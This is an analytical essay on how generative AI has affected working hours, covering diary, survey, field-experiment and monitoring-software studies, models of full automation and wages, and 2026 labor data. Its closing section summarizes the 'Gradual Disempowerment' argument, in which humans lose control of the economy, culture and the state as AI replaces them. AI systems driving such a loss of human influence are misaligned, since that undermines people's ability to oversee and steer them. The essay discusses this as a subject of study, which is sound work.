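Several governments have recently shortened the standard week without cutting pay. Carry and colleagues report that Colombia decided in 2021 to go from 48 hours to 42, Chile went from 45 to 40 in a 2023 reform, and Mexico adopted a cut from 48 to 40 in 2026. A Brazilian proposal is still pending. Spain's parliament blocked a reform in 2025 that offered employers nothing to offset the cost. Of the eleven countries they compare, only France and Belgium combined the shorter week with payroll tax cuts, so the French estimate without tax cuts is probably the better guide to what the new laws will do.

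Some business leaders expect AI to shorten the working week. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) cites Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, who predicts a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades, and Bill Gates, who has suggested a two-day week. Schawbel doubts this will happen and quotes Mark Dixon, the head of the office company IWG, who argues that businesses can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours.

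Dixon's objection applies to a single firm today, but not to an economy in which everyone's productivity has risen. Going from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay requires 25 percent more output per hour. If output per hour grows 2 percent a year, that takes about eleven years, provided workers take the whole gain as time off instead of higher weekly pay. Americans have had several such periods since 1938, but the legal standard is still 40 hours.

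## What has generative AI done to working time so far?

Generative AI has saved many users an hour or two of work a week, but there is no good evidence yet that it has shortened the working week. One American study finds that it lengthened the week by almost four hours in some occupations, which is hard to believe given how few people used it at the time. A field experiment and payroll records point to much smaller changes. Observations at one company suggest that AI made work busier, and software logs from many others are hard to interpret. Most of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2025, when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

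### American diaries before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so almost all of that year's diaries in the American Time Use Survey predate it. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) compared those diaries with the ones from 2023. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. If ChatGPT affected working time, hours should have changed more in highly exposed occupations than in others.

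Jiang and colleagues found that hours rose in the occupations exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2023, working time grew by 3.75 hours a week more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours. They adjusted for differences in age, education, family, state and industry, and excluded the technology sector because they wanted to study people who use AI instead of those who build it.

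The paper covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023, but the 3.75-hour figure is based on only 8,148 diaries. Working time varies widely from one diary to the next, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. The comparison also covers only one year on each side of the release, so it can't show whether hours in exposed occupations were already rising.

Remote work could explain some of the increase. Many exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do at home, and in Pabilonia and Vernon's data, remote workers' hours had caught up with on-site workers' by 2023–24. If some of that catching up happened between 2022 and 2023, it would be included in this method's estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

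Jiang and colleagues used patents to measure exposure to AI over the full twenty years. They took the most cited 1 percent of American AI patents from each year and had a language model score how closely each patent matched the tasks of each occupation. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with working 2.25 more hours a week. But highly exposed workers, such as management analysts, could work different hours from less exposed ones, such as barbers, for many other reasons. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time, the figure fell to 1.15 hours.

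For most of those years, "AI" meant something different from a chatbot. The influential early patents include one for handwriting notes on a screen and one for completing words automatically. The 1.15 hours is therefore partly evidence about ordinary office software, which earlier studies had rarely linked to working time. It suggests that such software was associated with slightly longer hours, though a patent can match an occupation's tasks without people in that occupation having used the invention.

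### Could ChatGPT have added almost four hours in 2023?

Not many people were using ChatGPT at work in 2023. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, cite a Pew survey from February 2024 in which 20 percent of employed Americans said they had ever used it for a work task. If ChatGPT changed only its users' hours, the extra hours that each of them worked must have been

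$$\frac{3.75}{u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}},$$

where $u_{\text{high}}$ and $u_{\text{low}}$ are the shares of people who used it in the more and the less exposed occupation.

If 40 percent of people in the more exposed occupation used generative AI and nobody in the other did, each user would have worked more than nine extra hours a week. With shares of 30 and 10 percent, which seem more realistic, the figure is almost 19 hours. Danish users were saving about an hour a week in 2024, so it seems unlikely that the tool added even nine hours to a user's week.

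People who never opened ChatGPT might also have worked longer, because their managers expected more or they feared for their jobs. But Jiang and colleagues found no increase in complaints about job security among exposed workers who reviewed their employers online. Chance seems a better explanation for much of the 3.75 hours. If the true effect were at the bottom of the confidence interval, each user in the first example would have worked a little over two extra hours, which is at least possible.

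Jiang and colleagues also report that working time rose only in occupations where people did not already work long hours, and conclude that AI mainly affects people with more manageable schedules. The data can't support this conclusion, because only 925 diaries came from occupations that already averaged 45 hours or more a week, and the estimate for those occupations has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 hours a week.

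### Why AI might lengthen the working day

Even if the estimate is too high, the study's explanations are worth testing. They build on a standard model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker receives a fixed salary plus a share $\beta$ of her measured output. In a simple version, an hour of effort produces $k$ units, $c$ is how quickly effort becomes tiring, $r$ is how much she dislikes risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random noise in measured output. The best contract for both sides, and the effort $e$ it leads to, are

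$$\beta = \frac{k^2}{k^2 + rc\sigma^2}, \qquad e = \frac{\beta k}{c}.$$

AI can make the worker more productive, which raises $k$. Suppose $k$, $c$ and $r\sigma^2$ all start at 1, so she receives half of what she produces. A 10 percent rise in productivity then raises her effort by 20 percent, because she produces more per hour and her employer also gives her a larger share.

AI can also help employers monitor staff. When measured output depends heavily on luck, a large share $\beta$ would make the worker's pay too unpredictable, so the employer keeps it low. Better monitoring reduces this noise, and halving the noise in this example raises her share to two thirds and her effort by a third.

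This version of the model leaves out the income effect, so higher pay never leads people to work less. Jiang and colleagues add it back through workers' bargaining power. Workers with strong bargaining power keep more of the gains from AI, become better off and choose to work less. Otherwise, the gains go to owners or customers, and nothing offsets the pressure to work longer.

To test the productivity explanation, the researchers had a language model judge whether each patent would help workers or replace them. Hours rose most in occupations that AI mostly helped. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this scale was associated with 2.8 more hours a week. Hourly pay was also higher in these occupations, as the explanation implies.

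The evidence on monitoring comes from the switch to remote work in 2020. Among 65 occupations that people could do from home, weekly hours afterward rose by about 2.2 in those more exposed to surveillance technology. Self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such increase, but they make up only a tenth of the survey, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect. The test also covers monitoring software during a pandemic, not ChatGPT.

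Bargaining power also seems to matter. In places and occupations with many vacancies for each job, the increase in hours was smaller by 2.9 hours, which is as large as the average effect. The increase was also smaller in industries where firms had more power over prices, although this was clear on only one of two measures. Hours therefore grew most where firms competed hard for customers but not for staff. This fits the earlier point that competition between employers can let workers choose between more money and more time.

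### Korean workers who saved time

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that AI reduced working time. Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025, of whom 37 percent had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Respondents reported their actual working hours, excluding breaks and idle time. They then chose their main tasks from a list and estimated how AI had changed the time each task took and how much of it they got done.

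Workers who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the average saving was 1.4 percent. About half of users reported little or no change, while a few reported saving more than 20 percent. Solving problems and analyzing data took 12 percent less time with AI, and preparing teaching materials took 10 percent less. Ten of 156 tasks took longer, and most of those involved physical coordination or customer complaints.

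People who saved more time did not produce more; the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as on-the-job leisure.

Average output can rise even when the correlation between time saved and extra output is near zero. Suppose AI lets one worker save 10 percent of her time, a second produce 10 percent more and a third do both, while a fourth gets nothing from it. The correlation is exactly zero, but average output has risen by 5 percent. Errors in people's answers would also push the correlation toward zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI. Some were still learning how to use it, but others may have found it hard to estimate their output.

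Suh and Oh's figures for on-the-job leisure don't fully support their conclusion either. Among users, leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, but it should have risen by 3 points or more if all the saved time had become on-the-job leisure. Less than half of the saved time therefore seems to have been used that way. People may have left work earlier, or spent the rest on tasks that weren't on their list.

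The survey is still the best evidence that some workers quietly keep part of the time AI saves them. Suh and Oh point out that many salaried employees have a fixed amount to produce and little reason to exceed it. Users who saved more time reported larger gains in job satisfaction, even when their output hadn't changed.

### A field experiment, payroll records and scientists

People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, which makes most of these comparisons hard to interpret. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, avoided this problem by assigning access at random. They studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom got an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month experiment, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular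 hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

This is the most reliable evidence that AI can save time at work. But the software recorded only what people did in certain programs, not how long they worked in total. The firms also gave the assistant to individuals, while their colleagues worked without it. If everyone in a team has it, managers may start to expect more from all of them.

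In Danish payroll records, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out any change in total hours larger than 2 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the American diaries, in which Jiang and colleagues found an increase of 3.75 hours, or 11 percent of average working time in their sample. If both findings are right, the American increase must be either mostly unrecorded work, such as the unpaid evening work that payroll records miss, or specific to the United States. Danish workers have strong unions, so they may have been better placed to refuse longer hours.

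Even large time savings may not shorten the working week. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. However, 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. AI can help a biologist come up with ten hypotheses in an afternoon, but each may still take months to test in the laboratory. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

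Two of the three organizations behind the survey develop AI, and self-reported time savings are unreliable. A growing backlog also doesn't show that the scientists worked longer, since a list of ideas can grow without anyone working more hours. But the backlog helps explain why they might not feel they had gained seven free hours.

### Busier work at a technology company

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), reprinted from Harvard Business Review by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports on a study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed work there two days a week from April to December 2025, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

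Employees used AI to take on work that colleagues had done before. Product managers and designers began to write code, for example, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Some of this work might otherwise have justified hiring someone. AI also created work for the engineers, who had to check and finish what their colleagues had produced with it, much as email saved senders time but took up more of recipients' time.

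People also worked during moments that used to be breaks. They typed requests to the AI at lunch or while waiting for a file to load, and some sent a last one before leaving their desks so it could work while they were away. Many kept several tasks going at once, such as writing code themselves while AI produced another version. They often enjoyed this at the time but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

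Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that such voluntary effort can become compulsory. When people produce more with AI, others get used to the higher output and come to expect it. This resembles the autonomy paradox among BlackBerry users, except that here the pressure comes from visible output as well as fast replies.

Ranganathan and Ye did not measure working hours, so their study can show how work became more intense but not how much the working week lengthened, if it did. They studied a single technology company with enthusiastic staff, which is an unusual workplace, and had no comparison group of similar people without AI. They describe the research as still in progress.

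Reports of very long weeks at AI companies are even weaker evidence of how using AI affects working hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that several top researchers and executives were working 80 to 100 hours a week. Their companies were racing each other to build better models, and the researchers and executives could become very rich if they succeeded, so they would have had strong reasons to work such hours even without AI tools.

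### What monitoring software recorded in 2026

ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring office workers, summarizes data on 163,638 employees between 2023 and 2025 in *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026). For 10,584 of them, the company compared the 180 days before they began using AI with the 180 days after. Time spent in each category of work software increased by at least 27 percent, and time spent on email doubled. According to Fortune (2026), ActivTrak called it "unambiguous" in the full report that AI does not reduce workloads.

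The rest of the report is hard to reconcile with that claim. It reports that 80 percent of employees were using AI, yet the average workday got 9 minutes shorter, falling to 8 hours and 44 minutes. The share of employees whom the company considered at risk of burnout also fell. If AI had doubled people's email and increased everything else by at least a quarter, the average day should have become much longer. People may instead start using AI when they take on a bigger job or a new project, which would also increase their email.

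In late October, ActivTrak published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), which uses data from April to September. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 9,140 workers at 467 companies. AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, presents these as hours of active work, but Tech Times UK describes them as the span of the workday, which can grow without any extra work.

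AI probably did not cause most of the difference. ActivTrak counted people who used AI for less than ten minutes a day as light users. If the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours covers all users, as Tech Times UK implies, then even light users' days were at least 48 minutes longer than non-users' days. So little AI use could hardly lengthen a day that much. More likely, people who spend longer at their computers have more occasions to use AI.

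The heaviest users may not have had the longest days. They did 18 more minutes of after-hours work than non-users, and after-hours work made up about 32 percent of the day in both groups. Assuming the percentages refer to the same workdays, these figures are consistent only if the heaviest users' days lasted about 8.4 hours, the shortest in the range.

An earlier ActivTrak report found a difference of only 8 minutes between users and non-users, according to HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak*. AI's effect on the workday may have grown since then, but the number of users has grown too. As AI spreads, the remaining non-users become an increasingly unusual group, perhaps with more part-time staff or more work away from the screen. The gap could therefore widen without AI changing anyone's hours.

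In both ActivTrak reports, AI users concentrated for shorter periods. In the autumn data, heavy users averaged 38 minutes of uninterrupted work, compared with 48 minutes for light users. This fits what Ranganathan and Ye saw, though the difference may also arise because people whose jobs already involved many small tasks found AI more useful.

Other companies that sell workplace software have published surveys with conflicting findings on what happens to saved time. Hubstaff's *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026) finds that the saved time brings neither relief for employees nor more output for employers. But in research by the video-call company Zoom, workers reclaimed about 30 minutes a day, which they used for errands and exercise, according to Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*. If Zoom's figure is right, some workers are getting back more than two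 hours a week.

### AI at home

Blank and colleagues studied the effect of ChatGPT at home, using browsing records from computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They sorted websites into leisure uses and "productive" ones, which included education, job searches and looking up information.

Households that adopt ChatGPT may be changing in other ways at the same time. A student who starts college, for example, may begin using it and also spend less time on games. To account for this, Blank and colleagues predicted adoption from what households did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites a chatbot could partly replace were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later.

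By this method, Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by roughly four and a half (an increase of about 150 log points). Time on productive tasks, including time spent in ChatGPT, did not change. They then use a model to infer that productive tasks became 76 to 176 percent more efficient.

The estimate for leisure is so large partly because exposure only weakly predicts adoption. A household whose exposure was one standard deviation higher was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. If its leisure browsing grew by just under 4 percent more than another household's, the method attributes the whole difference to those 2.5 points and multiplies it by 40 to estimate the effect of adoption. Any part of the difference that has another cause is multiplied too. For instance, households that did a lot of online learning or job hunting in 2021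 may have had less need for either once the pandemic eased.

It is also unclear where the extra leisure came from. Time spent on productive browsing stayed the same, so the leisure must have replaced something the data don't cover, such as phone use, television or chores. If people watched videos on a laptop instead of a phone, they gained no leisure.

The result for productive tasks resembles that of the washing machine. If ChatGPT made people twice as efficient at these tasks and they still spent as long on them, they must have done about twice as much. Someone planning a holiday, for example, might compare six hotels instead of three.

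### How the findings can fit together

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things:

| Study | Sample | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 8,148 American diaries, 2022–23 | Time spent working | +3.75 hours a week in more exposed occupations |
| Suh and Oh | 5,512 Korean workers, 2025 | Users' own estimates of active working time | −3.8% |
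| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 workers at 66 firms | Email time in software logs | −2 hours a week for users |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers, two years after ChatGPT | Recorded hours | Less than 2% either way |
| Codreanu and colleagues | 637 scientists, 2026 | Hours they thought they saved | Nearly 7 hours a week |
| ActivTrak | 9,140 office workers, 2026 | First to last activity of the day | 48 to 90 minutes longer for users |

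A hypothetical employee is paid for eight hours a day and used to be active for seven of them, between 9 a.m. and 5:30 p.m. AI now saves her half an hour. She spends 15 minutes of it on a walk and 15 on an extra report. At 9 p.m. she spends five minutes reading an answer the AI prepared while she was away.

Her payroll record still shows eight hours. Her active time has fallen by ten minutes, or about 2 percent, but the span of her day has grown from eight and a half hours to just over twelve. If asked in a survey how much time AI saves her, she will probably say half an hour. She also produces more now. Researchers could conclude that AI shortened her day, lengthened it or left it unchanged, depending on which of these figures they used.

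Different measures can't fully explain why the American result conflicts with the others, though. Time diaries record actual work, so the employee's diary would show slightly less work, but Jiang and colleagues found a large increase. Their result may be a chance finding, or American workers may have responded differently.

Later diaries could help settle this, because many more people used AI at work in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. If ChatGPT lengthened the week in exposed occupations, hours there should have kept rising relative to those in other occupations. If the gap shrank instead, the 3.75 hours was probably due to chance or to some other change in 2023.

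## What would happen to hours if AI could do most paid work?

As long as AI leaves people some essential work, pay would probably rise and hours per worker would keep falling slowly. If AI could do all work more cheaply than people, pay would no longer rise with productivity, and working hours would depend mainly on who owned the AI. Its owners could stop working, while people with no income besides wages might have to work longer for less pay or find no job that could support them.

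### Why the past may not carry over

Earlier machines saved time on some tasks and left others that only people could do. The power loom still needed a weaver to watch it, so people could spend the time it saved making more cloth or other goods. If AI can run the loom and make the other goods too, selling more creates little work for people.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat the economy as a collection of tasks that differ in complexity, with AI taking over more of them as it improves. In a much simpler version, making $200 worth of goods takes ten hours of human work, one hour on each of ten tasks. AI takes over the tasks one by one at almost no cost, and competition between employers passes the gain on to workers:

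| Tasks left to people | Human hours per $200 of goods | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $20 |
| 5 | 5 | $40 |
| 1 | 1 | $200 |
| 0 | 0 | What AI costs for an hour of the same work |

### When AI does some of the tasks

If AI does half of the tasks, an hour of human work produces twice as much and pay doubles. People can then buy twice as much, so employers need as many hours as before. This resembles what happened over the last two centuries. If people respond to higher pay as they did then, doubling their pay would shorten a 40-hour week to about 35 hours, and total employment would not have to fall.

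The raise depends on having enough computers. If there were only enough to replace a few workers, most people would keep doing the same ten tasks and produce no more per hour than before. Pay would stay at $20, and the owners of the computers would get the gain.

Pay can also fall, because workers who lose their tasks compete for those that remain. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and the accumulation of capital, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. If automation outpaces capital accumulation, wages may decline even if AI never takes over every task.

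### When a few human tasks remain

In the example, the last human task pays $200 an hour. If hours respond to pay as they did in the past (a $\nu$ of 0.2), this tenfold raise shortens a 40-hour week to about 25 hours.

That assumes everyone can do the last task. Suppose only ten people in a hundred have the skill it takes. Those ten can finish only as many goods as before, so total output does not grow. They now earn $200 an hour, and the other ninety have nothing to contribute. Real tasks depend on each other less rigidly than this, so some of the ninety would find other work. But Korinek and Suh get a similar result in one of their scenarios, where automation sharply devalues most people's work while a shrinking fraction of "superstar" workers earns ever more.

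The superstars may not work short weeks, either. Their high pay lasts only until AI can do their work, and someone who expects to earn $200 an hour for three years has good reason to work long hours now and rest later. Average hours could then fall a long way without anyone working a comfortable 25-hour week, because some people would be overworked and many would have no job.

### When AI does everything more cheaply

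In Korinek and Suh's model, if there is a limit to how complex tasks can get, AI eventually does them all, and wages rise at first and then collapse as full automation approaches. They ran scenarios in which full automation takes five years and 20 years, to match the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all the work people do. These dates warrant the same caution as Chandar's forecasts in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, which he recommends treating as an "instructive device" because they hold everything else fixed, including how tightly governments control AI.

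Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn afterward. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. An hour of human work is then worth at most what it would cost to have AI do it. If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work with $5 of computing, no employer will pay the accountant more than $5 for that hour.

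Comparative advantage ensures that people can find work at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. This weakens the common objection that there will always be jobs for people, even if AI is better at everything, because computing power is limited and it makes sense to leave some work to humans. Restrepo agrees that people could still work and earn something, since each hour they work frees computing power for other uses.

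Some work might stay entirely human. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and supplementary otherwise. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Some supplementary work may always be left to people, but only where they do it for less than AI would cost.

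This conclusion is weakest for services that customers value because a person provides them. Restrepo argues that patients would come to accept an AI therapist if it were good enough. But if some diners insist on a human waiter at any price, the cost of computing doesn't limit waiters' pay, which could rise as those diners get richer.

Wages would shrink toward zero as a share of total income. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second, and one human brain $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. By this crude measure, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. But he thinks computers could reach $10^{54}$ operations a second in the long run, which would make human work a negligible part of the economy.

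A tiny share of a huge economy could still be good pay. Restrepo proves that total wages would never fall below their level in an economy with no computing power, because people could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce for each other as they did before AI. Today's economy already has computing power, so total wages could still fall below today's level. The proof also covers only the total, so many individuals could earn less than before.

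### Are people like horses?

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920, but about 3 million by 1960. Railways had increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from stations, but tractors and trucks later took over nearly everything horses did. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always some wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

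The comparison with horses shows how a technology can first raise demand for a kind of labor and later make it almost worthless. But horses could never move to new kinds of work, unlike farm laborers' children, who took jobs in offices. The number of horses also fell because farmers stopped breeding them, whereas employers don't decide how many people there are. Most importantly, people can own land or shares, and a family that does gains when these become more valuable, even if its labor does not.

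People, unlike horses, could also form Restrepo's no-AGI zone. But its members would need farmland and energy, and might have to outbid companies that could use both more profitably to run AI. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That helps landowners but not tenants who have only their labor to sell, and the comparison with horses fits those tenants best.

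### What if productivity grew by 10 percent a year?

Suppose AI raises productivity by 10 percent a year, and people respond as they did in the past. Hours then change each year by the factor $\gamma^{-\nu}$ introduced earlier:

$$1.10^{-0.2} \approx 0.981.$$

Hours would fall by about 1.9 percent a year. A 40-hour week would shrink to 33 hours after ten years and 20 hours after about 36. People would still take most of the gain as income, and their spending would grow by almost 8 percent a year. If $\nu$ is 0.15, as the worldwide figures since 1800 suggest, halving the week would take 48 years.

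This calculation assumes that pay rises as fast as productivity. If pay did not rise, the rule would predict no change in hours, however fast output grew. If people instead received the gains as dividends, their hours would fall much faster than the rule predicts, as they did for the worker who inherited a trust.

### Leisure or joblessness?

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing, according to Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026). If 100 people each work 40 hours a week, either change cuts their total from 4,000 hours to 2,400. Tabarrok says people spent about 30 percent of their lives working in 1870 and spend about 10 percent today, and nobody complains that washing machines took away the work of washing by hand. He would welcome a fall to 5 percent over the next 50 years.

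The total is the same, but income is distributed very differently. At $20 an hour, a three-day week gives each of the 100 people $480 a week. With 40 percent unemployment, 60 people get $800 and 40 get nothing. The decline since 1870 was mostly welcome because wages were rising and families or pensions supported many of those who didn't work. Fortune also objects that companies are not reducing workers' hours, even where AI has cut eight hours of work to as little as two.

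If AI holds wages down, how much people work will depend on their other income. Take the earlier example of a worker who needs $400 a week to survive, and suppose that AI pushes her wage down to $5 an hour. Her hours then depend on what she receives each week from shares in AI companies or from the government:

| Other weekly income | Hours of work | Total weekly income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 91 | $457 |
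| $200 | 66 | $529 |
| $400 | 40 | $600 |
| $600 | 14 | $671 |
| $800 | 0 | $800 |

With no other income, she works 91 hours a week, even though her work is hardly needed. If her wage fell below about $3.60, she couldn't earn enough even by working every waking hour. A minimum wage would rule out such low pay, but employers might then use AI instead of hiring her. With $800 a week in other income, she stops working and is better off than in any other row. The technology is the same throughout the table, so whether she has leisure or lives in poverty depends entirely on who receives the income from AI. Restrepo suggests sharing that income through a universal income, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns.

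### Could shorter weeks absorb the gains?

*Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (Baker, 2026) argues that even a surge in productivity need not cause mass unemployment, because countries can shorten the working week and year. Its author, an American economist, was responding to Bill Gates's claim that AI would take away jobs. Baker points out that American workers average 1,800 hours a year, compared with 1,690 in Canada, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany.

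Suppose AI raises American productivity by a third over ten years, which Baker considers far more than almost any economist predicts. Americans now work 270 billion hours a year (150 million people at 1,800 hours each). Baker says the same output would then take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per person. The correct figure is 202.5 billion (270 billion divided by one and a third), or 1,350 per person. His point still holds, because that is slightly more than Germans work now.

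Getting people to take the whole gain as time off is harder. With a $\nu$ of 0.2, a one-third rise in pay would shorten the working year only to about 1,700 hours. Baker also says that "fewer hours mean more jobs", but the shorter week in France and similar European reforms did not create jobs. These reforms are not an exact test of his idea, because they raised the cost of an hour's work before productivity had risen to match.

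Two of Baker's readers raised other objections. One asked whether employers would pay less for a 30-hour week. The other expected employers to maintain the 40-hour week and keep the profits, as the reader believed they had done since the 1980s. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, had already argued that a four-day week will most likely come with four days' pay. Futurism reports that he bases this on the long-standing gap between productivity and pay in the United States.

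If hourly pay rises by a third, 1,350 hours will earn as much as 1,800 do now. The dispute is therefore about whether pay will rise with productivity. Baker argues in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026) that it did between 1947 and 1973, when productivity grew by about 3 percent a year and strong unions helped spread the gains. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute similarly blames slow wage growth on employers' power over workers rather than on technology.

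That period is a good precedent for sharing income but not for sharing time, since hours per American adult hardly changed. Unions could also bargain for higher pay because employers needed their members. If AI can do a worker's job for $5 an hour, a law that gives her a 30-hour week at her old weekly pay makes AI even cheaper by comparison. Baker's plan could work well while people still do essential tasks. Once AI does everything more cheaply, people would need another source of income as well as shorter hours.

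### What the labor market shows so far

American employment figures show weak hiring but no mass joblessness. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, partly because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, warns against overreacting to a single report and doubts that the labor force is really shrinking. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job held steady at 80.7 percent.

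Working hours show little sign of falling either. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives the average private-sector week as 34.4 hours, about the same as when ChatGPT came out four years earlier. Hourly pay rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so workers had no real raise to take as time off.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI have increased. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, up 71 percent from October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Cuts attributed to AI reached 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. Technology companies used to account for most of them, but the firm's Andy Challenger says consumer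 goods makers and insurers now cite AI too (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

These numbers are still small. The year's AI-related cuts amount to fewer than one job per thousand employed Americans, and announced layoffs of all kinds were down 41 percent from the year before. Some of the planned cuts may also take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Employers may also attribute cuts to AI when the cause is poor sales, because AI is a more flattering explanation.

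However, layoff counts miss jobs that companies leave unfilled, and these losses would mostly hurt people looking for their first job. CFi.CN notes that AI has affected early-career workers more than others. Investment in AI is creating some work for people for now, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

So far, the data look most like an economy in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest. But the data are a poor guide to whether this will last, because in Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages also grow for years before full automation makes them collapse.

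## Does this history support fears of a gradual loss of human control?

The history of working hours gives only weak support to these fears. Many people could afford to work less than they do, but competition was only one reason they didn't, and laws and union agreements often overcame it. A stronger argument for these fears is that people have had power partly because employers and governments needed their work. The history of working hours can't be used to test that argument, because employers and governments needed workers throughout the period it covers.

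### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people fairly well today, and give two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on people to function. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas all want to earn money, and she has money to spend because her own work is useful to somebody. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody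 has ever seen an economy without it.

Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They contrast these states with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. A government that hardly taxes its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

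The next step in the argument is that AI weakens this dependence. If AI does most of the work, most income no longer goes to workers, who then have less to spend and pay less tax. An automated security force has no soldiers who might disobey. Culture could change too, because harmful ideas have so far needed human followers, and those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly critical set of notes on the paper, praises this point and adds that cultures have had to keep people economically productive. AI systems could spread ideas even if those ideas ruin people or leave them unproductive.

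A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will then be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a state that does so may fall behind other states. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which leaves fewer people able to do the work later. Humans could gradually lose control in this way even if nobody wants that result and each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

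Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution could rescue the others. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. In a milder outcome, people would grow richer but have less and less say over what happens. In a worse one, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to meet basic needs.

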